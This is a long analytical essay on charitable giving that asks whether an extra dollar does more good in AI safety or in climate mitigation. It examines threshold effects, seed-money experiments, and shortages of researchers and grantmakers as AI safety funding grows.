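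The commenter also said that donors had done well by looking for neglected causes, as long as they examined why others had neglected them. The author thought this could be very important evidence and asked for examples. Another commenter suggested that money spent in a little-studied field buys more information, which can guide later giving. The author wasn't sure, since information about a crowded field like climate can redirect the money of many more donors.

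### Evidence that would separate the two readings

A survey like that of Orensten and colleagues could ask foundations why they don't fund AI safety. A donor should lower the multiplier if most said they had examined it and expected grants to achieve little, but should count the gap almost in full if most said it was outside their mission or they had never considered it. Published lists of rejected grants would be better, because they record what funders did. One commenter on the forum post praised GiveWell for naming charities it had looked at and set aside, and wished more grantmakers did the same.

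Reviewers with no stake in either field could also compare the best unfunded projects in each. If donors are well informed, these projects should be about equally valuable per dollar. The choices of funders who compare causes are less useful as evidence, because many of them use neglectedness as a criterion. Berger, for instance, told Smith that Coefficient doesn't spend more on American democracy partly because the cause isn't as neglected. A funder who picks AI safety because it is neglected hasn't independently confirmed that another dollar does more good there.

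If funding tracked value in both 2025 and 2026, the value of doubling AI safety funding must have more than tripled in a single year relative to the value of doubling climate funding. More productive research might explain part of that change, but a late correction by Coefficient and new money from the OpenAI Foundation fit the record better. This suggests that much of the 2025 gap had little to do with the quality of the funding opportunities.

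## The view that small fields face thresholds and increasing returns

The multiplier of 27 depends on a small field's first dollars doing the most good. If a field has to reach a certain size before money achieves much, the first dollars may do less good than later ones, and a small budget becomes a reason to give elsewhere. This is an objection to premise 4.

### Why returns might rise at first

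Fixed costs are the simplest reason for increasing returns. 80,000 Hours' *Stop assuming ‘declining returns’ in small charities* points out that a small organisation takes about as long to register as a large one. A bigger organisation can also hire specialists instead of relying on one person to do everything. 80,000 Hours therefore thinks a charity's fifth employee can easily add more than its fourth.

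Political influence can also have thresholds. In *A Theory of the Critical Mass*, Oliver, Marwell and Teixeira (1985) imagine residents calling city hall about a pothole. In a middle-class area, the first call gives a 40% chance of a repair and the sixth brings it to 90%. In a poor area with little influence, 20 calls bring the chance to only 1%, 40 calls to 10% and 60 calls to 90%. A vote in parliament has a sharper threshold, because a bill that needs a majority fails whether a campaign wins over 40% of the members or none.

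Researchers may also need a critical mass of colleagues. Kenna and Berche (2010), in *Critical mass and the dependency of research quality on group size*, analysed British university groups' ratings in a 2008 national assessment. A group of N people contains N(N − 1)/2 pairs who can work together, so in their model its output grows faster than its headcount until it is too big for everyone to collaborate. They estimate that size from the ratings and define critical mass as half of it, which gives about 13 people in physics, 6 in applied mathematics and no more than 2 in pure mathematics. In computer science, three values fit the data about equally well, roughly 6, 16 and 25.

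The evidence for a critical mass is mixed. Good groups attract more people, which could also help explain why large groups look better, though Kenna and Berche think this effect is secondary. *Academic research groups* (2015), a later account of the same theory, acknowledges that several analyses of citation counts found no sign of a critical mass.

These figures describe groups, and a field can contain many groups. If each AI safety researcher costs $300,000 a year (an illustrative assumption), the field's $0.55 billion in 2025 would pay for about 1,800 people, or more than 70 groups of 25. A critical mass of that size is a reason to fund fewer, larger groups, which a donor can do without leaving the field. 80,000 Hours likewise expects increasing returns more often within organisations than across a whole problem, and is unsure whether even very small fields have them, because early work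 also shows later donors where to look.

Movements whose members recruit others are a harder case. If every recruit brings in one more person, each dollar spent on recruiting does twice as much, but the hundredth dollar does no more than the first. Returns increase only if each new recruit costs less as the movement grows. This can happen because an idea with 1,000 supporters seems less odd than one with ten. 80,000 Hours thought this was happening at Giving What We Can, which asks people to pledge part of their income to charity. Its membership roughly doubled in 2014 with a staff of five, and the cost of each new member was falling.

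In a competitive market, the companies that survive have usually grown past the stage of increasing returns, because a company at that stage can expand, undercut its rivals and take their customers. The forum post that modelled informed donors points out that charities and research fields can't rely on competition to make them grow. Donors would have to notice that a bigger field would do more per dollar and then move their money, and if they don't, the field could stay too small for years.

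### A small field on an S-shaped curve

On a graph, these returns form a stretched S. The curve starts almost flat while early money pays for things that achieve little by themselves. It steepens as each extra dollar builds on earlier spending, then flattens again once the best projects have been funded. The slope, which is the marginal value of a dollar, is low at both ends and highest in the middle.

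Suppose a small field has logarithmic returns above $2 billion a year, and that below that level an extra dollar is worth less the less funding the field has. The table compares the value of the next dollar in this field and in one that has $15 billion, roughly the size of climate philanthropy. Above $2 billion, doubling the funding is worth the same in both fields.

| Small field's annual funding | Multiplier if returns are logarithmic throughout | Multiplier if marginal value rises in proportion to funding up to $2 billion | Multiplier if it rises with the square of funding up to $2 billion |
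|---|---|---|---|
| $0.1 billion | 150 | 0.4 | 0.02 |
| $0.5 billion | 30 | 1.9 | 0.5 |
| $1 billion | 15 | 3.8 | 1.9 |
| $1.8 billion | 8.3 | 6.8 | 6.1 |
| $4 billion | 3.8 | 3.8 | 3.8 |

At $0.5 billion, close to AI safety's total for 2025, the comparison with climate depends heavily on the assumed shape of the returns curve. If marginal value rises in proportion to funding, the next dollar still does slightly more good in AI safety than in climate. If it rises with the square of funding, the next dollar does half as much good in AI safety. So increasing returns alone aren't enough to make the next dollar less valuable in the smaller field. The curve also has to be nearly flat at that field's current level of funding.

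The three columns show nearly the same values at $1.8 billion, AI safety's expected total for 2026. A donor who worried about a $2 billion threshold in 2025 has much less reason to worry now that the field has grown.

### A known threshold

In the extreme case, a field achieves nothing in a year when its funding is below $2 billion, and a fixed amount of good, W, in a year when its funding reaches that level. If the field now has $0.5 billion a year, a lone donor who adds $10 million raises that to $0.51 billion and achieves nothing, however large W is.

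A donor with $1.5 billion can cross the threshold alone. The same gift to climate would be worth a ln(16.5/15), or 0.095a, which is 14% of the value of doubling climate philanthropy. The donor should choose the small field if W is greater than 0.095a, but has to give again every year to keep the benefit.

The donor with $10 million could also try to attract other donors. Suppose the gift raises by one percentage point the chance that others supply the missing $1.49 billion. The gift is then worth 0.01W, and it beats giving to climate if W exceeds about 10% of the value of a climate doubling. But if the other donors would otherwise have given their money to climate, the break-even value of W rises to about 23%.

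Oliver and colleagues work through a similar case, in which residents need $100,000 for a legal fight to save a local school. Jones will lose $30,000 if the school closes, and he has $10,000 to contribute. His money alone would raise the chance of winning by 1.56 percentage points, which is worth $468 to him. If his gift leads his neighbours to give the other $90,000, he comes out $20,000 ahead.

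The neighbours could also sign an agreement that returns everyone's money unless they all pay. If the agreement covers the full $100,000, contributing $10,000 makes sense for anyone who stands to lose more than $10,000. Without an agreement, giving the first $10,000 makes sense only for someone with about $641,000 at stake. Unlike Jones, a donor comparing causes also has to consider what the other contributors' money would have done elsewhere.

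### Concave and convex giving

A curve is concave where its slope falls as funding grows and convex where it rises. An S-shaped curve is convex at first and concave later. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum works out how the two shapes should change a donor's behaviour.

With concave returns, a donor can give each dollar where its marginal value is highest, as Open Philanthropy tried to do in global health, and will usually fund several projects. Donors who agree about values and facts don't need to coordinate, and a small error in judging a project leads to only a small error in its funding.

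Convex returns favour concentrating money on one project. Suppose two projects each do good equal to the square of their funding in millions of dollars. A donor with $10 million achieves 100 units by backing one of them, but only 25 + 25 = 50 by splitting the money equally. Convexity can even justify gambling. Because $20 million would achieve 400 units, this donor would gain on average from staking everything on a double-or-nothing bet with more than a 25% chance of winning. Carl Shulman mentions a milder gamble in the comments, the donor lottery, in which small donors pool their money and a random winner allocates all of it. The winner has good reason to research the options properly because there is more money to give.

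A donor who compares projects by their marginal value can also choose the wrong one. A project that does nothing until it has paid its start-up costs will look worse than one with modest early results, even if it would do far more once fully funded. A small change in the donor's opinion of such a project can change the right gift from nothing to a very large sum. Donors also need to coordinate, because ten donors who each pick a different project may not fully fund any of them.

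The post suggests that donors compare whole projects instead of single dollars. They would estimate how much of a problem each project could solve if things went reasonably well, what a serious attempt would cost, and how likely it is to succeed. They would then fund the project with the best average value that fits their budget, much as investors choose startups. The author offers this as a rough heuristic and doesn't think returns to effective altruism as a whole are convex.

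None of this is a reason for a donor to prefer the larger field. A donor with $10 million who thinks AI safety projects have high fixed costs could fund one project in full. Giving to climate instead makes sense only if no worthwhile AI safety project fits the budget, or if the field as a whole is stuck below a funding threshold.

### When nobody knows where the threshold is

Donors rarely know that a threshold is at exactly $2 billion. Suppose instead that it could be anywhere from $0.5 billion to $50 billion, with each doubling equally likely to contain it. As in the earlier model of a problem of unknown difficulty, expected returns are then smooth and logarithmic. Adding $10 million to a field with $0.5 billion has a chance of crossing the threshold of

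ln(0.51/0.5) ÷ ln(50/0.5) ≈ 0.43%

That is small, but it beats the same gift to climate if crossing the threshold is worth more than about 22% of the value of doubling climate funding. By contrast, the lone gift was worthless when the threshold was known to be $2 billion.

As with problems of unknown difficulty, a confident best guess can also make a gift look too good. A donor with $100 million who is sure the threshold is at $0.6 billion overestimates the gift's value by a factor of 25, because under the wider range the gift has only about a 4% chance of crossing the threshold. Under that range, the gift will probably make no difference, so it is worth making only if the small chance of crossing justifies the cost.

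Smoothing doesn't help when people know roughly what a solution must cost. In Cotton-Barratt's example of a COVID vaccine, nobody needed an exact figure to see that $2 million was far too little and that $200 billion might be enough. To apply the example to AI safety, a critic would have to name an equally expensive and necessary item that $1.8 billion a year can't buy.

The value of early donations also depends on whether the threshold applies to annual or cumulative spending. If a piece of research needs $2 billion in total, the first $10 million is as necessary as the last, provided somebody eventually pays the rest. If the threshold is annual, spending in a year that falls below it produces no lasting progress.

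### Early money that brings in later money

Cotton-Barratt adds that early work on a problem often leads to more spending later, which can make expected returns roughly logarithmic again. The vaccine was an exception, because far more than $2 million was obviously going to be spent whatever the first researchers did.

*Seeds to Succeed* (Bracha, Menietti and Vesterlund, 2009) tested a theory of early gifts by the economist James Andreoni. Students were paired, and each could pay up to ten units into a shared account. The account returned 50 cents per unit to each player, but only if their combined payments reached a fixed cost. When that cost was six units, a player who covered it alone spent $3.30 and got back $3, so a player who expected nothing from the other had no reason to pay. Andreoni's theory implies that two people who give at the same time can both end up giving nothing, and that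 a visible first gift can prevent this.

The theory's prediction failed when the fixed cost was six units. Players who chose at the same time gave more than they did with no fixed cost, apparently to make sure they covered it, so there was no shortfall for a visible first gift to fix. When the fixed cost was higher, players who chose at the same time often failed to fund the account, and showing the second player the first gift solved this problem. The results suggest that early money is most useful for getting others to give when fixed costs are high.

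List and Lucking-Reiley (2002), in *The Effects of Seed Money and Refunds on Charitable Giving*, ran a similar experiment with real donors. They wrote to 3,000 households on behalf of a new environmental policy centre at the University of Central Florida, whose planned work included climate change. They asked each of six groups of 500 households to help buy a $3,000 computer, and told them that the centre already had 10%, 33% or 67% of the price, depending on the group.

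| Share of the price already raised | Seed money in the two campaigns | Gifts from 1,000 households | Households that gave | Average gift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $600 | $581 | 3.7% | $15 |
| 33% | $2,000 | $1,668 | 6.4% | $26 |
| 67% | $4,000 | $3,260 | 8.2% | $40 |

Only the campaigns that started at 67% of their goal reached it. List and Lucking-Reiley also promised half of the groups a refund if their campaign fell short, which raised giving by about a fifth.

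The experiment is good evidence that early money attracts more, but the pattern doesn't look S-shaped, because each extra dollar of seed money brought in about 80 cents both between the first two rows and between the last two. Bracha and colleagues note that such results could also arise because donors take a large first gift as a sign that the charity is good. Households buying a computer are also very different from foundations deciding whether to enter a new field.

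How much early gifts to AI safety increased later ones depends on how much of the later money would have come anyway. Advances in AI and the rise in Anthropic's value probably explain part of the recent growth in funding. In Chuzeville's base scenario, the field would have enough money to pass a $2 billion threshold by 2028 even without a small donor's gift today. That gift could still bring the date forward, which might matter a great deal if advanced AI arrives soon.

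Predictable funding may do more than the same amount given unexpectedly. According to a comment on the Centre for Effective Altruism's post about returns functions and funding gaps, returns can increase across the budgets a charity might expect for the coming year, because it can plan around them, while unexpected money during the year is more likely to have diminishing returns. A promise of several years' support could therefore help a charity cover a fixed cost that a series of unplanned grants wouldn't.

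### Which parts of climate work have thresholds

Climate legislation has the clearest threshold. In 2022 the US Senate passed the Inflation Reduction Act, which contained large subsidies for clean energy, by 51 votes to 50. One vote fewer would have stopped it. Campaigners couldn't have known years earlier that the margin would be so thin, so the expected value of their work rose much more smoothly with funding than the actual result did.

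Technology costs can also create thresholds. A clean product may sell slowly while it costs more than the polluting alternative, then spread fast once it is cheaper. Costs usually fall gradually as production grows, so the jump in sales comes from buyers switching. The pooled orders for efficient fans in India are a documented small-scale example, since a single small order would have given manufacturers much less reason to lower their prices.

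Both examples come from a field that receives about $15 billion a year in philanthropy, so large fields can have thresholds too. Some parts of climate work may be below a threshold. A forum commenter who looked into adaptation to extreme heat found no organisations working on it and concluded that there was nowhere to give. Adaptation isn't counted in the mitigation total, but a neglected country or industry within mitigation could be in the same position.

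### Which parts of AI safety have thresholds

Some AI safety research needs a lot of computing power. The computing that NVIDIA has promised to British research is worth $50 million a year on average, about 9% of what philanthropists gave the whole field in 2025. Few small groups could pay for that. But researchers can rent computers by the hour and run many experiments on smaller models, so the cost rises in steps that most funders can manage. One large donor can also now cover a big start-up cost in full, as with the $160 million grant to Resolution.

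The effect of a safety standard could jump once adoption passes a threshold. If only one company runs a demanding test, its rivals may gain an advantage by skipping it, but if every leading developer runs it, the test could change the whole industry. The mechanism is plausible, but it is hard to name an AI safety standard whose effect has already jumped this way.

Legislation is again a better example. In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required developers of the most expensive AI models to take precautions against catastrophic harm. The governor vetoed it, so the campaign produced no law that year. In 2025 the state enacted SB 53, a narrower transparency law. If the first campaign helped prepare for SB 53, the money spent on it had some value, even though a bill either becomes law or doesn't.

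In both causes, the thresholds with the best evidence apply to single projects, and a field made up of many such projects can still have smooth returns. Suppose a field has 100 possible projects that each need $20 million and achieve nothing with less. If donors complete them one at a time, best first, total returns rise in 100 small steps that approximate a smooth curve with diminishing returns. Premise 4 fails only if most of the good depends on one very large step, or if donors spread their money across so many projects that few get finished.

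### Signs that a field is below its threshold

The most direct sign of increasing returns would be a rise in results per dollar as the field grows. This can be tested because AI safety funding is on course to more than triple between 2025 and 2026. Under logarithmic returns, the next dollar at the 2026 level does about 30% as much good as it did in 2025. If the field was on the early, flat part of an S-shaped curve in 2025, the next dollar should now do more good than it did then. Reviewers could rate finished projects from both years without knowing when donors funded them. Better AI tools may also have made researchers more productive, so reviewers would have to allow for that, perhaps by comparing groups whose budgets grew with those whose budgets didn't.

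Funders could get some evidence sooner by asking organisations what they would achieve with half their budget and with twice as much. The objection would gain support if most expected that doubling their budget would more than double their results, and could name the fixed cost that currently limits them, though applicants have an obvious incentive to answer this way. A list of projects that failed after raising only part of their budgets would be stronger evidence. Useful results from many small, unconnected grants would be evidence against a field-wide threshold.

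## The view that AI safety cannot yet use much more money

A field can receive money faster than it can find people to do the work. AI safety funding is on course to more than triple between 2025 and 2026, but training an experienced researcher takes more than a year. If the extra money mostly goes unspent or funds weak projects, premise 5 fails and the next dollar does less good than the logarithmic formula implies.

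### Money and people

Suppose a field's work needs both money and skilled people. Let L be the number of skilled people it has, and M the number its money could support at a normal cost for salary, equipment and office space. A simple formula for the amount of useful work done in a year is

Q = 2ML / (M + L)

If M and L are equal, Q is equal to both. If L is fixed, no amount of money can raise Q above 2L, because the extra money only buys assistants, computing and better equipment for the same people. Suppose also that returns to useful work are logarithmic, so that V = a ln Q. The value of extra money then depends on how long people have to respond to it:

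Within one year, L fixed: dV/dM = aL / (M(M + L))

In the long run, L growing in step with M: V = a ln M, and dV/dM = a/M

In the long run, returns to funding are logarithmic, with η = 1. Within one year, η is 1 + M/(M + L), which equals 1.5 when money and people are in balance. As money becomes plentiful relative to people, η approaches 2, and each doubling of funding then cuts the value of the next dollar to about a quarter of what it was.

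Suppose a field has 1,000 people and $300 million a year, or $300,000 per person. Donors triple its funding to $900 million a year and keep it there. Organisations use the money to recruit and train people, but they can't expand their staff by more than 25% a year.

| | Staff | Useful work | Good gained each year | Value of the next dollar that year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the increase | 1,000 | 1,000 | none | 100% |
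| Year 1 | 1,000 | 1,500 | 0.41a | 17% |
| Year 3 | 1,563 | 2,055 | 0.72a | 23% |
| Year 5 | 2,441 | 2,692 | 0.99a | 30% |
| Year 6, when staff catch up | 3,000 | 3,000 | 1.10a | 33% |

In the first year, tripling the money produces only 37% of its eventual gain, rising to 90% by the fifth year. The value of the next dollar initially falls to one-sixth of what it was before the tripling, then recovers to almost the one-third that logarithmic returns predict.

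Nobody has estimated this formula for AI safety, and the real limit could be looser or tighter. Computing can replace some human work, and it will replace more if AI systems do more of the research. Higher salaries attract people from other jobs, but they also raise the cost of employing people already in the field, so the same budget supports fewer people. Fundraising can also take up weeks of founders' and senior researchers' time.

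### How many people the field has

*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025), a forum post with the most detailed public count, estimates that the field has about 1,100 full-time staff, up from an estimated 400 in 2022. Roughly 600 do technical work and 500 do policy, governance or advocacy. The author made an intuitive guess of each organisation's staff numbers after looking at team pages, LinkedIn profiles and published work.

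People who work in the field dispute the numbers. The list shows 10 technical staff at the Center for Human-Compatible AI, where a researcher counted about 18. It shows 25 at the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, but a researcher there thought perhaps a quarter of them did relevant work. Another commenter noticed that the author kept raising the figures for past years, and calculated that the current total would be 50% to 100% too low if the pattern continued. The author thought changes in method explained part of the pattern. The count also leaves out people who do safety research at universities or companies without calling it that, so the true number is probably well above 1,100.

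How much more money the field can absorb depends more on its growth rate than on its total size. The author's fitted curves give growth of 21% a year for technical staff and about 30% for other staff. The 21% figure is probably too low, because the author assigns each organisation its present size in every year since it was founded, which overstates the field's past size and leaves out growth within organisations. But even the rise from 400 to 1,100 in three years, which partly reflects better counting, is only 40% a year.

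Funding is growing much faster than staff. If staff grew by 30% between 2025 and 2026, the tripling of philanthropic funding would multiply the money available per person by about 2.5. Undercounting staff by the same proportion in both years wouldn't change this result.

Experienced people seem to be the scarcest. MATS, a programme that pairs new AI safety researchers with mentors, interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in late 2025. It concluded that organisations lack senior researchers who can supervise junior ones, which makes them extremely selective about hiring, and that AI automation is raising the standard for new staff. MATS has a stake in this finding because it trains and places researchers, but other evidence also suggests a queue of junior researchers. One researcher expects AI safety fellowships to turn out 2,000 to 2,500 people in 2026, although many programmes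 accept fewer than 3% of applicants. If there are too few supervisors for these juniors, a larger training budget won't help much until some of the juniors have become supervisors.

Money does attract people over several years. *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* reports a 2023 survey in which 329 people named their most important influences. A quarter named a university group, 20% named 80,000 Hours and 12% named effective altruism conferences. Donors can fund all three. The answers mostly reflect events from 2020 to 2022, so a donor who funds such programmes today shouldn't expect many experienced staff from them before the end of the decade.

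### The shortage of grantmakers

Funders also need people to choose the grants. In *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, Luke Muehlhauser tells applicants that a new grantmaker at Coefficient Giving would probably direct more than $30 million in the first year and could direct more than $100 million. He adds that if Coefficient hires one fewer grantmaker, the money usually sits in an account for another year. He was recruiting for his own team, so he had reason to make the job sound important.

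Hazell (2026) estimated in *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker* that 30 to 60 people worldwide investigate and recommend AI safety grants full time. He spent 20 minutes on the estimate and has little confidence in it. Including managers and advisers would raise it to perhaps 70 to 90. Hazell had just left Coefficient for another funder, Astralis, and was encouraging people to enter the profession.

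Based on Manifund's totals, 30 to 60 grantmakers would have handled about $10 million to $19 million each in 2025. The same number would have to handle $31 million to $62 million each in 2026. Hazell found that Coefficient's programme staff grew by a factor of 2 to 2.5 between the end of 2022 and the end of 2025, or 26% to 36% a year. The number of grantmakers, like the number of researchers, is growing much more slowly than funding.

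Marcus Abramovitch, a commenter on Muehlhauser's post, doubted that the field needed more grantmakers. He extrapolated the staff estimate to 1,400 people and assumed 50 grantmakers, or 28 people per grantmaker. If a typical organisation has ten employees, each grantmaker handles about three organisations, and some of those grants are simple renewals. Many of the 1,400 work for companies or governments and don't need grants.

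A Coefficient grantmaker replied that 1,400 was probably too low, and that the better comparison was with everyone who could work on AI safety if funded. Abramovitch wasn't persuaded. He wrote that on some views that group includes nearly everybody, and that if there is too much money for the available projects, perhaps some grantmakers should run projects themselves.

Neither side can settle this with a ratio, because grantmakers do different kinds of work. Assessing a submitted proposal takes much less time than active grantmaking, in which funders identify a gap, recruit a founder and help start an organisation. Muehlhauser's team has moved towards active grantmaking because nobody was sending good proposals for many of the gaps it saw, and it closed an open call for proposals to free up the time. The team therefore needs more grantmakers partly because of the kind of grants it now wants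 to make.

Coefficient's hiring bar also limits the number of grantmakers. Coefficient received more than 1,500 applications after Muehlhauser's post. He explained that it often ends a hiring round with places unfilled because too few candidates meet its standard, and managers have little time to train the others. Several commenters found this hard to reconcile with the claim that millions of dollars were waiting to be granted. One suggested using outside reviewers part-time, as other fields do.

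Since then Coefficient has saved grantmakers' time by shortening its investigations and requiring approval for a typical grant from only one person besides the investigator. It approved $10 million for the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman to set up an institute 12 days after first talking to him. Of all the grants above $20 million that Coefficient has made for catastrophic risks, most were made in 2026. Larger grants need fewer grantmakers per dollar, but the organisations that receive them must then find people to do the work. Coefficient reports that there are more promising projects than people to work on them.

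Aaron Scher, another commenter, asked what evidence would show that more grantmakers would help. He argued that if there were plenty of money and many strong applicants, existing grantmakers could lower their standards and approve more. He thought there was plenty of money but few strong applicants, so extra grantmakers would be useful only if active grantmaking works. He wanted to see a production function, a formula relating grantmakers, money and applicants to results, but hadn't seen evidence that would support one.

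Hazell's best example of what a small early grant can do is MATS. Coefficient gave the programme its first $250,000 in 2019, when it was a side project by some students. The first cohort had five fellows, and the programme had no permanent full-time staff. Cohorts now have around 100 fellows, and MATS reports that over 80% of its alumni work full-time on AI safety and security. Coefficient picked this example because it turned out well, so it doesn't show how often such grants succeed. MATS also took about six years to reach its current size.

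### A 31-fold rise in money

The largest inflow may still be ahead. In July 2026, Chuzeville published an informal scenario model of how much philanthropic money could reach AI safety, strictly defined, and how much the field could use well. He stresses that it isn't a forecast, and it rests on his own assumptions about share prices, when donors can sell, how much they give and how fast the field can grow.

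In the base case, available funding rises from $0.22 billion in 2025 to $6.84 billion in 2028, a factor of 31. Usable funding rises to only $0.92 billion, a factor of 4.2. Unused funding accumulates to about $20 billion by the end of 2032. The field can first use the full annual amount in 2033, and by 2035 it could use $14.86 billion, more than twice what is available.

When the shortage ends depends on how fast usable funding grows. To rise from $0.92 billion in 2028 to at least $6.84 billion in 2033, it has to grow about 49% a year. If it grew 30% a year, close to the higher estimate for staff growth, it would reach that level around 2036, and at 21% a year, around 2039.

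The size of the inflow is just as uncertain. All of it comes from Anthropic's founders and the OpenAI Foundation, and both begin to give on a large scale in 2028. Each percentage point in the founders' assumed combined share of Anthropic changes annual funding by $326 million, more than the whole field received in 2025 on Chuzeville's definition.

Actual funding may already exceed the model's figures for its early years. Chuzeville's 2025 figure is 39% of Manifund's 2025 total. If the same share applied in 2026, strictly defined funding would be about $0.7 billion, but his model has only $0.41 billion available in 2027. Under the same assumption, usable funding could grow only 30% over the next two years. Either the field is already close to spending more than it can use well, or Chuzeville has underestimated its capacity.

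A forum writer preparing a course for new grantmakers warns that no philanthropic field this young, with so little capacity, has ever successfully handled this much new money. For comparison, US government spending on biodefence took ten years to rise about 22-fold, and a government can draw on established laboratories and agencies.

In 2022 the FTX Future Fund, backed by a cryptocurrency exchange, greatly increased the funding available for AI safety, and people left their jobs to start organisations in the field. The exchange collapsed within months, and the organisations had to compete for the remaining funding. The harm came from losing the money, so the episode doesn't show that the field couldn't have used it. But it gives organisations a good reason to hire cautiously when the next donors' wealth depends on the share prices of two companies, and that caution makes the field slower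 to absorb money.

### Good grants left unmade

The evidence against the objection comes mostly from the same people who complain about the shortage. While at Coefficient, Hazell regularly saw plausibly fundable proposals rejected or delayed because nobody had time to assess them properly. If he is right, the field still had good uses for money and lacked only the means of getting it to them. A donor's money may therefore sit unspent if it goes to an overstretched funder, but it can do as much good as the formula predicts if it goes directly to one of the delayed projects.

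The blogger Scott Alexander pressed Muehlhauser on this point. He named five organisations that he thought could each use another $10 million well: Palisade, Apollo, METR, MATS and Tarbell. He also pointed out that the Survival and Flourishing Fund hires people, sometimes including him, to spend a month or two investigating and then direct millions of dollars. He argued that if this works, choosing grants must be fairly easy and Coefficient should be able to do the same, and that the fund should stop if it doesn't.

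Muehlhauser wouldn't discuss particular groups, but he gave four reasons why an organisation that Coefficient admires might still want money:

- It wants funders other than Coefficient, and their money is scarcer.
- It could do some good with the money, but not enough to meet Coefficient's standard.
- It only recently became able to use more, and Coefficient can't reassess every grantee every few months.
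- It is waiting in Coefficient's queue.

Only the second reason suggests that the value of another dollar has fallen. In the other cases the organisation has a good use for the money, and an outside donor could supply it immediately. Muehlhauser didn't estimate how common each case was, so his answer doesn't show how much good an outside donor could do by filling the gaps.

Coefficient's growth is some evidence that AI safety can still use more money well. Its technical safety team tripled in size in about a year and increased its grants from $40 million in 2024 to more than $140 million in 2025. The team judged that the impact per dollar stayed about the same. In the people-and-money model, this would mean that grantmakers had been the scarce input and that researchers hadn't yet become scarce. But the team was judging its own grants soon after making them, and it published the result while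 trying to hire.

The figures for 2026 are more impressive but harder to interpret. In August alone, Coefficient committed as much to technical safety, security and fieldbuilding as in all of 2025. A funder can commit money quickly, but hiring the people who will use it may take years, so commitments can rise quickly even when useful work doesn't. The results of the 2026 grants would be better evidence, but most of those grants are only months old.

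Coefficient Giving claims that outside donors can find grants two to five times as cost-effective as Good Ventures' marginal grant. If Good Ventures' next grant does less good because the field lacks people, a donor with access to these other grants could recover most or all of the loss.

However, Coefficient bases the claim mainly on who gives the money. Good Ventures has a limited scope, and grantees want other funders. New funders may also spot what Coefficient has missed. For example, in 2025 the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund was already supporting technical research that Coefficient had been slow to fund. New funders can have these advantages even if the field cannot use much more money overall.

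They should also shrink as other donors arrive. By Manifund's figures, Coefficient's share of the field's funding falls from about 70% in 2025 to 54% in 2026, so money from elsewhere is becoming less scarce. Coefficient made the claim in an appeal for donors who could give at least $250,000 a year, and it hasn't published the estimates behind it. Donors who rely on its recommendations will also use some of the grantmaker time that Coefficient says it lacks.

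### Whether climate philanthropy has the same limits

Climate funders report similar problems in some areas, such as the shortage of grant-ready organisations that Menon and Dooley mention. But climate giving grew by about 20% between 2023 and 2024, slowly enough for staffing to roughly keep up. Climate is also a much larger field, with more experienced people who can train new ones. A shortage of people therefore probably reduces the value of the next dollar less for climate mitigation than for AI safety.

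A field can seem to lack capacity because a search missed organisations already working in it. The forum commenter who found no organisations working on adaptation to extreme heat had studied the subject for a prize competition. The commenter judged climate adaptation in poorer countries to be important and neglected, but concluded that money couldn't do much until somebody created organisations to spend it. A reader soon pointed out a non-profit that the commenter had missed.

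An outsider who finds no organisations to fund has only weak evidence that none exist. In August 2025, ClimateWorks and other funders asked for proposals to protect city residents in South Asia, South-East Asia and sub-Saharan Africa from extreme heat. *Building resilience to extreme heat* (Brown, Hitt and Gasteiger, 2026) reports that they received 1,827 letters of interest in six weeks, from organisations in 70 countries requesting nearly $2 billion in total. ClimateWorks had never dealt with 63% of these organisations. The comparison with the commenter's search is imperfect, because the call came some years later and some of the groups may have been new or may have adapted existing projects to fit it.

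Letters of interest are weak evidence too, because they take little effort to write. Of the 1,827 applicants, 78 (about 4%) submitted full proposals. *Meet the grantees from our global call for extreme heat solutions* (Brown, Hitt and colleagues, 2026) lists 11 projects that will share $9.3 million, less than half a per cent of the amount requested. The Rockefeller Foundation (2025) had announced that the fund behind the call would help deliver over $50 million for adaptation, so the small total doesn't mean that only 11 projects deserved support. The ClimateWorks staff conclude that the field has the people and ideas and needs only money, but they were asking other funders to contribute, and nobody outside ClimateWorks has assessed the rejected proposals.

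The funders also took a year after the call to award the grants. Selecting projects is slow in climate work as well, even when thousands of organisations want the money.

Brown and colleagues partly attribute the response to cuts in foreign aid, which have left many local organisations looking for new support. In the model, these organisations have more people than their money can support, so the next dollar puts experienced staff back to work and is worth up to twice as much as in a balanced field with the same funding. The heat projects aren't part of climate mitigation, but public funders have also cut other climate work, and a donor who can find the affected groups may achieve more with an extra dollar than the average for the field.

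### What the objection changes

The model can be used to estimate roughly how much a shortage of people lowers the multiplier. Suppose money and people were in balance in both fields in 2025 and remain so in climate. If the number of AI safety staff grows by 30% in 2026 while funding more than triples, the next dollar does about 57% as much good as it would in a balanced field with the same funding, and the 2026 multiplier falls from 8 to about 5. Staff growth of 21% or 40% gives nearly the same result.

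The multiplier would fall to 1 only if AI safety had about 15 times as much money per person as a balanced field, and current funding is far below that. But a donor who thinks doubling climate funding is worth six times as much as doubling AI safety funding would slightly prefer AI safety if there were no shortage of people, and the shortage is enough to make that donor prefer climate.

In Chuzeville's scenario for 2028, the comparison between AI safety and climate could reverse. If donors tried to spend all $6.84 billion on AI safety when the field could use only $0.92 billion well, the next dollar would do about half as much good there as in climate, assuming that doublings are worth the same in both fields and climate giving stays at $15 billion. If donors held back the surplus, a new gift would also have to wait to be spent. Its value would depend on what the field could do with it several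 years later, which a donor would need to compare with what the same money could do for the climate now.

Short of that, the objection mostly affects when and how to give. In the example of the 1,000-person field, a donor who gives $600 million in one year adds 0.41a. If the donor instead gives $120 million a year for five years, staff can grow to match the money, and the total gain is 1.44a, about three and a half times as much. With logarithmic returns and no limit on people, spreading the gift would increase the gain by only about half.

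Delaying grants is risky if advanced AI may arrive soon, because safety work that comes too late has no value. But a donor who expects only two useful years still does better to give $300 million in each than $600 million in the first. The gain is 0.72a, since organisations can use the first year to hire for the second. Promising the second payment in advance matters because an organisation that expects its funding to end has little reason to hire.

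A donor can also choose gifts that supply whatever is scarce. Paying senior researchers to supervise more juniors would relieve the shortage that MATS found, and a grant for computing helps people already employed. Neither requires hiring as fast as funding is growing. A small donor who knows a few organisations well can fund one that Coefficient hasn't had time to reassess, providing a grantmaker's judgement as well as money. A donor without that knowledge may have to give through a fund, and should ask how much of last year's money it has already paid out.

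## The evidence on whether the two causes have different returns curves

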